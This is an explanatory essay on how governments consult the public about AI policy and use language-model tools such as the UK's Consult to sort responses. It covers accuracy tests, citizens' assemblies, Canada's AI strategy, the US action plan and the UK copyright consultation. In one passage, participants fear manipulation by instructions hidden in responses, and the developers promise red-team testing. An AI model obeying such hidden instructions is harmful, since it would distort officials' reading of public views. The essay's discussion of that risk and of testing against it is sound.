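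Three denials are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were false, and the board had also heard from industry and local politicians. But one changed vote would have produced a tie, and most of the board's members were elected local officials, who have more reason than federal regulators to care how many people are on each side.

Machine-written text can also mislead when a real person or group sends it. In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Australian group opposed to renewable energy projects had sent a Senate inquiry a submission citing a wind farm that does not exist. The author said AI had helped with more than 100 submissions. Officials who take such submissions seriously have to check every reference.

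*AI in Public Consultation*, published by the Consultation Institute, which sells advice to public authorities, argues that language models let a motivated resident understand a long technical proposal in minutes instead of hours. If so, they weaken one cause of self-selection, the time needed to understand a proposal. They also make it easier for an organised group to pose as hundreds of residents.

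### Sorting responses with language models

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Staff traditionally read a sample, draw up a list of themes, and then read everything and label each response with the themes it contains. The Incubator for AI, a technical team in government, has built a tool called Consult that does much of this with a language model. DSIT's *Consult*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out the steps:

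1. The model expands each consultation question with background about the proposal.
2. It classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It goes through the responses in batches and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges duplicate topics and rewrites the list in neutral language. On advertising unhealthy food, for example, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".
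5. It goes back to every response and labels it with the topics that apply.

In the later version, officials edit and approve the list before the last step. A dashboard then counts how often each theme appears.

To measure accuracy, the team compares the tool's labels with those of human reviewers, using a figure called the F1 score. For one response it is:

F1 = 2B / (2B + T + R)

B is the number of themes that both found, T is the number that only the tool found, and R is the number that only the reviewer found. If the reviewer finds two themes and the tool finds one of them and no others, the score is 2 / (2 + 0 + 1), or 0.67. A score of 1 means complete agreement.

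*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test, which used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives results for a review of the water industry. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people checked 87,738 answers.

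| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | Not measured; 0.81 in an earlier test |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

On the two later consultations, Consult's labels matched officials' labels more closely than officials' labels matched each other. The design of the benefits test accounts for some of that, because reviewers started from Consult's labels and corrected any they thought wrong. They took a median of 19 seconds per answer, and people who check a plausible label that quickly will often leave it unchanged.

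Two reviewers separately corrected the same set of Consult's labels, so differences between the reviewers reflected both people's corrections, while differences between Consult and either reviewer reflected only that reviewer's. Consult would therefore tend to agree more with each reviewer than the reviewers did with each other, even if its labels were mediocre. The scores of 0.816 and 0.710 also came from different rounds, and officials had given feedback on the themes in between.

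An earlier test that DSIT describes seems to have been fairer. A senior adviser decided the correct themes for a sample of responses, and two other advisers labelled the same sample. They matched the senior adviser on 70–73% of themes, compared with 62% for an early version of the tool, which the team has since improved. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* describes a stronger method for a similar tool. The department and the Alan Turing Institute tested that tool blind, against datasets that people had analysed, and in live use, where reviewers could see its labels. They concluded that it was accurate.

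Consult saves a lot of time and money. It sorted more than 50,000 responses on the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking them. It has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, and the UK government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027. According to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), Australia used AI tools to help summarise submissions on rules for high-risk AI, but staff read every submission and respondents could opt out. Canada has also used language models to read submissions on its AI strategy.

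Nesta's 144 participants discussed Consult in 18 group sessions. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about government using it and 18% felt negative. Fewer were comfortable with the risks (42%), and 34% were not. When they could choose three safeguards from a list, 85% included human oversight. Many doubted that a model could understand slang, sarcasm or strong emotion.

More than three-quarters of participants remained worried about manipulation, such as someone hiding an instruction to the model in a response, after hearing the team's plans to prevent it. An agency had recruited the participants to reflect the population and paid them, so their views are a better guide to public opinion than responses to an open call would be. But Consult's developers had reviewed the scripts of the videos that explained the tool.

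### What a count of themes leaves out

A count of themes helps ministers see which concerns are common, but it is less useful for finding the comment that should change the decision. The retired test pilot who found mathematical errors in the draft on Chesapeake Bay oysters sent one comment, which a count of themes might record as a single mention of "concerns about the evidence".

The tests of Consult provide little evidence that it catches rare arguments. In Scotland, both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if its point was missing from the list of themes. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or marked general hostility, and reviewers later thought that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing points. In the benefits test, only the reviewers could mark an answer as outside the list,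 and they did so for 4.5% of answers. When the Incubator for AI compared how Consult and reviewers ranked themes, it left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses.

Small differences in labelling can matter even for the most common themes. On one Scottish question, Consult found 318 mentions of one theme and 277 of another. Reviewers reversed the order, with 250 mentions of the first and 329 of the second. Makinson and colleagues treated this as a minor difference because neither theme moved more than one place, but a minister who asked what people mentioned most would have received a different answer.

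Counting also hides the strength of the evidence. A response with five years of accident data and a one-line assertion can each add one to the same theme's count. Officials working on the benefits consultation could filter responses by weight of evidence on Consult's dashboard, but the published summary, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025), reports how often people raised each theme, not how well they supported it.

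The summary lists the ten most common themes for most questions and groups the rest under "Other" with replies that did not answer the question. On a proposed unemployment insurance scheme, 40% of responses fell under "Other", almost twice the share of the largest theme. Of the 47,983 responses, 33,220 answered questions that campaign groups had written in place of the department's own, so officials analysed those separately. They counted other campaign responses individually if people had used a template to answer the department's questions and could add their own comments.

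Sorting answers accurately can't make up for asking too narrow a question. When the government planned to tighten the rules for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, it asked only how to support the people who would lose the money, not whether to make the change. About half of those who answered objected to the change anyway. Ministers dropped it in mid-2025 after a revolt by their own MPs, months before the department published its summary of the answers in October.

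English courts may have to decide how much of the reading officials can leave to AI. Under the Gunning principles, a public body must conscientiously consider consultation responses. DSIT said in 2025 that it was still working with lawyers on how to use AI while ensuring that officials properly read and considered every response. *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its own evaluations, reports that in one of the earliest uses of AI to analyse responses, a call for evidence on digital inclusion, officials had to read all 800 responses to write their report. For the water review, staff sorted stakeholders' submissions with Consult and also read them in detail. If "stakeholders" mainly meant organisations, the respondents best able to write long submissions also had theirs read most closely.

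### Choosing people by lottery

Sorting the replies to a consultation cannot add the views of people who never replied. Citizens' assemblies address self-selection when they recruit members. Organisers invite people at random, then select members from those who accept so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. They usually pay members, which removes much of the cost of taking part.

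Even when organisers invite people at random, some self-selection remains because people can decline. For the UK's climate assembly in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and 1,748 people volunteered. The organisers chose 110 of them and made sure the group matched the population's level of concern about climate change, in case volunteers cared more than others. An assembly of that size still measures public opinion imprecisely. With a perfectly random draw, an evenly split vote would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

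In France, the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for the Climate, drawn by lot, met from October 2019 to June 2020 to work out how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to parliament, voters or ministers. He rejected three of the 149 proposals, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146 in principle.

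In 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government had adopted 10% of the proposals unchanged, weakened 37% and rejected 53%. A 2024 study by Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith for the London School of Economics found that the government had implemented about a fifth and partly implemented another half. The study's later date explains some of the difference, and how each source counted partial adoption probably explains much of the rest. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of their proposals.

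One proposal shows how hard it is to judge both adoption and influence. The convention wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the 2021 climate law set a weaker limit of two and a half. The government had already demanded that limit in May 2020, before the convention reported, as a condition of rescuing Air France. The members may have helped turn a condition on one airline into a law for all airlines.

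Irish assemblies have a more direct route to a decision. Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, so the government can put an assembly's recommendation to a public vote. Three assemblies have led to referendums:

| Assembly | Proposal and year of vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Constitution, 2012–14 | Same-sex marriage, 2015 | Passed, 62% in favour |
| | Lower minimum age for presidents, 2015 | Rejected, 73% against |
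| | Removing the offence of blasphemy, 2018 | Passed, 65% in favour |
| Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | Ending the constitutional ban on abortion, 2018 | Passed, 66% in favour |
| Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, 2020–21 | Wider definition of the family, 2024 | Rejected, 68% against |
| | New wording on care, 2024 | Rejected, 74% against |

Ireland's 2012–14 convention seated 33 politicians with 66 citizens, and later assemblies had only citizens and a chair. The best evidence of influence is on abortion, where members recommended wider access than many politicians had expected, and the law that followed the referendum allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. But governments chose the topics and which recommendations reached a vote. The 2012–14 convention recommended lowering the voting age, and no government held a referendum on it. In 2024 the government also weakened the assembly's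 wording on care. Members had wanted to oblige the state to support care, but the text put to voters required the state only to "strive" to do so.

Assemblies on AI have produced fewer results. From February to April 2024, while Belgium chaired meetings of EU ministers, 60 people chosen at random spent three weekends discussing how Europe should approach AI and gave their conclusions to the Belgian government. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, so the panel could influence only what came after it.

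In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped run two citizens' juries of 18 people each on whether AI systems should explain their decisions. The jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but wanted explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator's guidance, published in 2020, told organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. Officials might have reached that view without the juries, but the juries reported while the guidance could still be changed.

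The Incubator for AI publicly accepted the recommendations of the people who had assessed the Consult tool for Nesta. Participants had disliked the tool's reliance on OpenAI, an American company, and the team replied that it was already testing other models. It also promised to have the tool deliberately attacked to find ways of manipulating it, because participants thought manipulation was the worst-handled risk.

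## Open calls on national AI strategies

Few governments have held a citizens' assembly on AI. Governments that want the public's views usually publish an open call, often while writing a national AI strategy. A strategy sets out what the government hopes AI will do for the country, where public money should go and what rules may follow. Most of these aims are not legally binding.

The influence of an open call on a national AI strategy is hard to trace because the government usually publishes no alternatives and often no draft. In an American environmental review, commenters can ask for one of the published alternatives and later check whether it was chosen. No law obliges a government writing an AI strategy to answer the comments, and in most countries nobody can ask a court to review how it handled them. English courts are a partial exception, because they enforce the Gunning principles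 on fair consultation.

Strategies also tend to be so broad that most respondents can find something like their own request in them. Someone who asked for "trustworthy AI" will see those words in the final text whether or not an official read the submission.

### Forty-three strategies, four visible effects

The widest survey of these consultations is *Missing Persons* (Aaronson and Zable, 2023), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It found 43 AI strategies across 68 countries and the European Union as of October 2022. Eighteen governments had tried to involve citizens in writing theirs, and 13 of those had issued an open call. Only four (Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay) showed how comments had changed the text.

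Four out of 13 is a low rate, but it counts only documented changes. A government can change its text without explaining why, or credit the public with changes it had already planned. A consultation can also have a visible effect and still be poorly run. Researchers at the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, cited by Aaronson and Zable, judged the processes in Chile and Uruguay inadequate because officials sought input late and did little to reach women, remote communities and people without internet access.

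Aaronson and Zable found that most calls drew few comments, mainly from people who already knew the subject. Their figures date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when AI policy interested few people outside universities and technology companies.

### Australia, the United States and Colombia

Two years later, Aaronson and Michael Moreno compared three calls in more depth. They asked how and when each government approached the public, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who took part, and whether it could show that it had used the comments.

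| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | Roadmap for ethical AI |
| Call open | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of published submissions | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Government's next text | January 2024 | July 2024 | 12 February 2024 |

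Colombia is the only one of the three that published a draft, so its draft and final texts can be compared. The science ministry released the draft two days before the call opened but didn't attach it to the announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. The ministry first mentioned the call on social media on 1 February, five days before it closed. Six days after the deadline it published the final roadmap, with the same structure and content as the draft and no sign of what the comments had changed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical staff had analysed the proposals and worked the relevant ones into the text. Staff could read 73 responses in six days, but they had little time to rethink the roadmap. The ministry had also consulted academics and business leaders before it wrote the draft, so those groups had probably already given their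 views.

In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked whether the government should restrict open models, whose weights (internal parameters) anyone can download. Its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, many of them technical. Most commenters answered only a few, and some seemed confused. The agency recommended against restricting open models for the time being, as many commenters had wanted, especially anonymous ones. The agency's report to the White House mentioned the request for comment but did not explain how the comments had shaped its conclusions, so their influence is unknown.

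Australia did the most to reach people. Besides the written call, officials held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 roundtables. In its interim response, the government linked specific concerns to specific actions and answered individual submissions, including one from an anonymous member of the public. It also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards for high-risk AI, a step many submissions had urged. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policies in response. That seems harsh on Australia in 2024, but fairer in light of later events. The expert group's term ended in September 2024, and in December 2025 the government dropped its plan for mandatory safeguards in favour of existing laws.

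Aaronson and Moreno also fault all three governments because less than 1% of the population responded. This standard is unrealistic. Australia would have needed more than 260,000 submissions to meet it, and if people still chose for themselves whether to respond, those submissions could have been as unrepresentative as the 510 it received.

### Canada's 30-day sprint

Canada's latest strategy is the best documented case, because the government published the questions, the raw answers, its experts' reports and its own summary before the strategy itself. Its intentions were also fairly clear beforehand. An earlier government had proposed a law on high-impact AI systems, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. That spring Evan Solomon became Canada's first AI minister. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa who has followed the process closely,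 recalls in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) that Solomon soon said his predecessors had "over-indexed" on regulation.

Solomon's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), ran its call from 1 to 31 October 2025. According to ISED's summary of the results, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), more than 11,300 people and organisations took part, the most in any ISED consultation. They gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions, or roughly six per participant. Individuals made up 83% of the participants. Among those who gave a location, fewer than 8% were in Quebec, where more than a fifth of Canadians live.

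The 26 questions came under eight headings, including research, adoption by business and government, commercialisation, investment and security. Three concerned safety and public trust, and one of those asked what regulations Canada needed. No question mentioned copyright, creative work or the environment, but respondents raised all three.

Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people, each assigned to one of the same headings. They were to consult their peers and report within about a month, and eventually produced 32 reports. The group working on safe AI had four members, including the chief AI officer of Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which represents creators and cultural industries, told a parliamentary committee that it deeply regretted the absence of anyone from its field (openparliament.ca).

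The procedure drew criticism from the start. Teresa Scassa, another Ottawa law professor, argues that short deadlines favour people with time and staff. She also recounts in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that Black scholars protested that the task force included nobody from Canada's Black communities, after which the government hurriedly added a Black law student. Civil society organisations boycotted the call over the deadline, the task force and what they saw as slanted survey questions, and launched a "People's Consultation on AI" that took submissions until mid-March 2026. The boycott probably made the official record less critical. The scholars' protest, made outside the consultation, changed the task force's membership within weeks.

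### How officials read the answers

ISED published its summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm. Officials had analysed the answers with a commercial survey program and a system they built from four language models, made by Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The system sorted each answer by question, theme and sentiment, much as the UK's Consult tool does. Staff reviewed the results at several stages, and parts of the AI output went directly into the summary. ISED estimated that this approach saved months.

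The summary leaves out useful information. ISED reported that the system put at least 90% of answers in the right category, but didn't explain how it had tested this. At that rate, the system could have misfiled up to about 6,500 of the 64,600 answers. A more serious problem is that the summary doesn't give the number of respondents who raised each theme. ISED wrote that "many" respondents wanted strict regulation of generative AI, which could mean 500 people or 5,000.

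Outsiders can at least check, because ISED put the raw answers and all 32 task force reports online. This was a marked change for Canada. Aaronson and Moreno had chosen their three countries partly because those governments published all the comments they could, and they named Canada as one that did not, for privacy reasons. Scassa thinks immediate publication should become standard.

*An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, February 2026), one of the first checks on the government's summary of the task force reports, compared it with summaries Geist had generated with ChatGPT and Perplexity. He found that the experts had bluntly blamed slow procurement and a shortage of capital for Canada's failure to turn research into large companies, and that some thought grants were doing more harm than good. Members also disagreed about regulation. Some wanted rules quickly, while others warned that broad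 rules would hold back Canadian firms and cover technology that Canada doesn't control. He found that the official summary instead presented balanced objectives and an apparent consensus.

Geist's method is open to the same doubts as ISED's, since he too relied on language models. The news site BetaKit had a reporter read all 348 pages, according to the blog Pixel Envy. But the softened summary may have mattered less than Geist feared. In the strategy, the government acknowledged "the uncomfortable reality" that promising companies leave, and it promised to become an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms, a phrase taken from the task force. Officials could read the 32 reports themselves, but nobody is likely to have read all 64,600 public answers, so the public's views reached the minister mainly through the summary.

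### Five demands, from the call to the strategy

The Canadian government released "AI for All" on 4 June 2026, after months of delay (Ha, 2026, *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*). The table traces five prominent demands from the responses through ISED's summary to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

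| Demand | Online respondents | Task force | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Strict regulation, independent audits, penalties and liability laws | Oversight, audits and "streamlined" rules; members disagreed on how much to regulate | No general AI law; a certification scheme, C$50 million for the AI safety institute, and separate laws on privacy and online safety |
| Control over creative work | Consent and payment before companies train AI on it | Mainly keeping companies' inventions in Canada | No mention of copyright; C$50 million to help creators use AI |
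| Data centres' use of energy and water | Ways to limit the damage | Clean energy as a competitive advantage | A general promise of "robust environmental standards", but no specific measure |
| AI education | Schools, libraries and lifelong learning | National curricula and teacher training | Free training for everyone, with libraries as partners |
| Canadian-controlled computing | Strongly in favour | Strongly in favour | A public supercomputer and C$700 million in affordable computing for smaller firms |

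The government largely granted the last two demands, on which the public and the task force agreed. On the first three, the public wanted more restraint than the task force did, and the strategy is closer to the task force's position. Global News described the same split, between ordinary Canadians who wanted "strong" regulation and scientists and business people who stressed AI's potential. A poll suggests that the people who answered the call weren't far from the norm, though those who choose to respond may be unusually worried. In a 30-country Ipsos survey in 2025, two-thirds of Canadians said that products using AI made them nervous, one of the highest shares in the survey.

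**Safety rules** became weaker at each stage. Online respondents asked for penalties, liability laws and independent audits. In the conclusion to its summary, ISED reported a "general consensus" on transparency, accountability and robust governance, supported by certification standards, audits and literacy programmes. Scassa pointed out that such tools are mostly self-regulation unless a law backs them, and called this a convenient consensus around the direction the government was probably taking anyway. The strategy then left out audits too. It includes a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" scheme to help people recognise trustworthy products, but does not require companies to join.

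Geist had expected the government to make audits and risk-based regulation central to the strategy because the public had so clearly asked for them. After the strategy was released, he reported that the government planned no AI-specific regulation. Solomon had promised "light, tight and right" rules, but Scassa told National Magazine that the government had achieved only "light".

In its defence, the government told a House of Commons committee that it was doubling the safety institute's budget and that leading figures in AI had welcomed the strategy, according to the Government of Canada's record. It also relied on other legislation. Within two weeks of the strategy it introduced a privacy bill that would move enforcement against companies from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety Commission. Geist (2026) objected in *Archive for June 15th, 2026* that such a change called for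 extended public consultation. The October call had included no question about who should enforce privacy law.

On copyright, respondents wanted companies to get creators' permission before training AI on their work, and to pay for it. ISED reported this, but in the conclusion the demand became advice to "protect Canadian intellectual property" with tax incentives, funding and regulatory frameworks. That phrase could mean stopping companies from using a novelist's book without asking, but it could also mean keeping an AI start-up's patents and code in Canadian hands. The strategy includes C$159 million for programmes that help firms protect and sell their inventions, but nothing on the use of creators' work without permission.

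The strategy doesn't mention copyright, although Solomon had promised in 2025 that it would (Global News, *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'*, 2026). Taylor Owen, a media scholar who had served on the task force, called the omission "conspicuous" (The Canadian Press, 2026). In a separate government consultation on copyright and AI in 2024, creators asked for protection, Google wanted an explicit exemption for AI training, and Cohere wanted the law to make clear that training is legal. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee backed the creators.

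Submissions may have had some influence despite the government's silence. Creators most wanted it to rule out an exemption for AI companies, and it has neither done that nor introduced one. Culture minister Marc Miller said in March that he saw no "particular need" to reopen copyright law, CFJC Today reported. Pressure from the two sides may have cancelled out, leaving the question to the courts, where Canadian news organisations are suing OpenAI.

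The government acknowledged concerns about **energy and water**, but its key actions include no commitments on either. ISED recorded environmental harm as a major concern for many respondents. The strategy presents Canada's clean electricity and cold climate as reasons to build more data centres. It promises to link new ones with clean power, environmental standards and local benefits, but does so in a descriptive passage, not in its list of "key actions". The actions on computing cover the supercomputer, large new data centres and better connections, with no limit on how much energy or water they use.

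Education and computing were already on the government's agenda. Officials had asked how much sovereign computing capacity Canada would need, so respondents who asked for more were supporting an idea officials had already raised. The federal budget of 4 November 2025, four days after the call closed, contained several of the sums that reappear in the strategy, including the money for intellectual property and C$1.75 billion to attract venture capital. Ministers must have settled these before anyone had analysed the answers. The call is more likely to have influenced the strategy's role for public libraries, which respondents had suggested and officials had not mentioned in their questions. But libraries are an obvious place to teach people about AI, so officials may have thought of the idea independently.

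Solomon sees far more of the public's views in the strategy. In his foreword he called it "exactly the pragmatic and prudent approach Canadians told us they wanted". He told BetaKit, in Soltys's *Q&A* (2026), that the government has long made sure everyone can use important technologies, from broadband to pencils. The strategy treats public distrust, like low literacy, mainly as an obstacle to adoption, and sets a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%. Many respondents had urged caution about adoption itself. Owen told The Logic that where the document gave specific direction, it was "an AI adoption strategy".

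Some decisions remain open because most of the safeguards still lacked detail in June. Cresswell (2026), in *‘Ambitious’ AI strategy leaves opportunities for input on implementation, lobbyists say*, reported that lobbyists saw room to shape how the government carries out the strategy. The 11,300 people who responded in October have no comparable way to influence it unless the government consults them again.

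### The US AI Action Plan

The American government ran a call of similar size that asked one question instead of dozens of sub-questions. In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. On 6 February the White House science office invited comments by 15 March on which actions should have the highest priority. It listed topics such as chips, energy and open-source models, but people could write about anything related to AI policy.

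The White House received 10,068 comments and published them in April. They came from AI companies, trade associations, universities, state and local governments, and large numbers of individuals, many of whom complained that AI companies were exploiting artists' work. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers signed a letter asking the administration not to weaken copyright. The White House released the plan, with more than 90 recommended actions, on 23 July.

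| Request | Who made it | Result in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partial: agencies should take a state's AI rules into account when awarding AI funds |
| Speed up permits and power for data centres | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Granted, including new exclusions from environmental review |
| Test models for national security risks | Anthropic | Granted, through a centre in the Commerce Department |
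| Protect companies' right to train on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Not mentioned |
| Keep copyright protection strong | Actors, musicians, film-makers | Not mentioned |

Companies got much of what they asked for, and Anthropic noted on the day the plan was released that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission. But the match is weak evidence that the comments persuaded anyone. Trump's order had already set the goal of American "dominance" in AI, and the call asked for ways to reach it without "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on business. A company that asked for faster permits was helping officials do what they already intended, while an illustrator who asked them to slow AI down was opposing their goal. Large companies could also make their case to White House staff in person, so even a request that did change the plan may not have done so through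 the call. The plan doesn't identify which comments changed it.

The partial result on state laws seems to have come more from politics than from the comments. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so the administration had little hope of fully overriding state laws in the short term. One of the plan's first recommendations was another open call, asking businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back.

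As in Canada, copyright seemed to be the subject that the most individuals felt strongly about, and the final document omitted it. But in a speech on the day the plan came out, Trump said that nobody could build a successful AI programme if they had to pay for every article and book a model learned from.

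## A preferred option dropped: the UK consultation on copyright and AI

The Canadian strategy and the American action plan both left out copyright, although creators in both countries had pressed hard on it. The British government consulted on copyright directly and said beforehand which option it preferred. Fifteen months later it dropped that option, so this is one of the few AI consultations where outsiders can compare a government's position before and after.

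Copyright lets authors, musicians and other owners decide who may copy their work. British law allows researchers to copy works they can lawfully read in order to analyse them by computer (data mining), but only for non-commercial research. A company that copies novels in Britain to train a commercial AI model normally needs a licence. The largest developers train abroad, usually in the United States, where they argue that the "fair use" rule covers their copying.

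After a consultation in 2021, the Conservative government of the time decided to change the law to let companies mine copyright works for any purpose, with no way for owners to opt out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024). The creative industries objected, and ministers abandoned the plan.

### Four options

The Labour government opened a new consultation on 17 December 2024 and gave people ten weeks to reply. The consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (UK Government, 2024), set out four options.

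| Option | For an author | For an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Can refuse or sell a licence, but struggles to find out who has used the work | Faces legal risk when training in Britain, which is hardest on small firms |
| 1. Licensing in all cases | Developers need express permission, even for models trained abroad and offered in Britain | Must buy licences or keep some models off the British market |
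| 2. Broad exception | Loses control over, and payment for, works that developers can lawfully access | Can train on those works for any purpose |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | Keeps control only by reserving rights in a form that machines can read | Can train on anything not reserved, but must be open about its sources |

Under the opt-out plan, a developer could copy drawings that an illustrator had posted online unless she had attached a machine-readable refusal. If the law required licences, the developer would have to ask her first. Copies of her drawings on a fan's blog might carry no refusal, and the government asked respondents what developers should do about those. The most widely used tool for refusing, a file called robots.txt that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid, could not reserve rights in individual drawings.

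The government called the opt-out plan "the primary object of this consultation". It said the status quo "cannot continue", and the first question asked whether people agreed that the opt-out was most likely to meet its aims. It intended to use the responses "to shape how we implement our proposed approach", which suggests that ministers expected to adjust the plan, not abandon it. But they also promised not to create an exception without rules on transparency and a workable way to reserve rights, and this promise later gave them grounds to drop the plan.

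### Who answered

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 of them through its online portal and the rest by email. According to the UK Government's progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 88% of portal users chose licensing in all cases, 7% no change, 3% the opt-out plan and 0.5% the broad exception. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences that people had stated by email, which lowered support for licensing to 81% and raised support for no change to 10%.

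If both sets of figures cover everyone who replied, only about a third of the emails asked for licensing in all cases, and about as many asked for no change. People who emailed gave more varied answers than people who chose from a list. The opt-out plan had 3% support either way.

About 80 intellectual property officials read the responses. The government had promised that people would do this without AI, although its own Consult tool could have sorted the responses in hours.

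The percentages describe the people who replied, not the public, as in any open consultation. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, which support about 7% of British jobs. The government acknowledged that the AI users who replied might not represent every sector that uses AI.

Just over 3,000 responses copied or adapted a campaign template, but these don't explain the lopsided result. Even if all of them came through the portal and backed licensing, support for licensing would still be about 83% without them. The public may well agree with the artists, but this consultation can't establish that.

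### What the technology firms wanted

Most technology companies favoured the broad exception or the opt-out plan. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the broad exception. Google supported a modified opt-out with a separate exception for research. The trade association techUK reported that some members saw the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to compete with the EU.

Their main argument was that strict British rules don't stop companies from training on British work, because they can train in another country. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, argued that Britain would miss the economic benefit. Many British start-ups adapt existing models to particular tasks, such as legal research. They copy material in Britain and can't easily move the work abroad, so the legal risk falls on them more than on OpenAI or Google.

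The creative industries replied that developers could buy licences and that the market for them was already growing. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. The government's report also cast some doubt on the technology firms' case, concluding that an opt-out might not decide where most companies trained their models, since energy costs, computing capacity and other countries' laws matter too.

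Oliver Ilott, a senior official, explained a deeper problem with the opt-out to a House of Lords committee. If opting out is hard, small creators can't do it, and the plan works much like the broad exception they feared. If it is very easy, most owners will do it and developers will gain little. Several developers raised the second objection. OpenAI added that if owners could opt out at any time, it might have to check its data, remove works and retrain its models repeatedly. The government had chosen the plan as a compromise, but many of the companies it was meant to help didn't want it.

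### Why ministers moved

The consultation was still open when the House of Lords began defeating the government over AI and copyright. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the Lords without a party, attached amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which originally did not cover copyright. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) records the first vote, and PYMNTS (2025) reports the third.

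| Vote in 2025 | For and against | What peers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145–126 | The data regulator to report on its enforcement of proposed new rules |
| 12 May | 272–125 | Rules making AI companies disclose the data they use |
| 19 May | 287–118 | Disclosure of training data, so that owners could identify their works |
| 2 June | 242–116 | A ministerial statement on infringement and a draft bill on transparency |
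| 4 June | 221–116 | The same statement and draft bill, which MPs had rejected |

The Lords could not vote down the opt-out plan because it was not in the bill. But on 22 May, three days after the third defeat, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told MPs he regretted that naming a preferred option had made him appear to take sides. He had believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together, but said "I now accept that that is not the case", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025). Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked Kyle that day whether he would have come with such detailed alternatives without the Lords' determination (Lewis 2025, *DSIT*). Kyle acknowledged the point. Without the defeats, he would probably have retreated later and more quietly.

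The final totals of the responses can't have caused that retreat. On 14 May a minister was still telling MPs that the government was "open-minded" and working through the 11,500 replies, and the percentages did not appear until December. But officials could see which way the replies leaned long before they finished counting.

The content of the responses seems to have mattered more than their number. In January 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Lords committee that the opt-out raised problems the government had not "anticipated or fully understood" before it consulted, and that the government had no workable version to offer. Her account partly overstates what the consultation revealed, because the government's own paper had described several of the technical problems. The developers' objections were probably more of a surprise. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, pointed out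 in the same session that many AI companies, large and small, had also opposed the plan (the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2026) has the transcript). Without the written responses, ministers might have kept defending a compromise they thought developers wanted, though the companies could also have corrected them in private.

The effect of **the artists' campaign** is the hardest to isolate because the campaign fed the other pressures. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest on the day the consultation closed, and in May hundreds of artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, wrote to the prime minister in support of Kidron's amendment. Interested groups wrote the templates that thousands of respondents used, and peers voted while famous musicians were in the news. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons culture committee,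 says in ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) that she was struck by how far concern spread beyond the star names.

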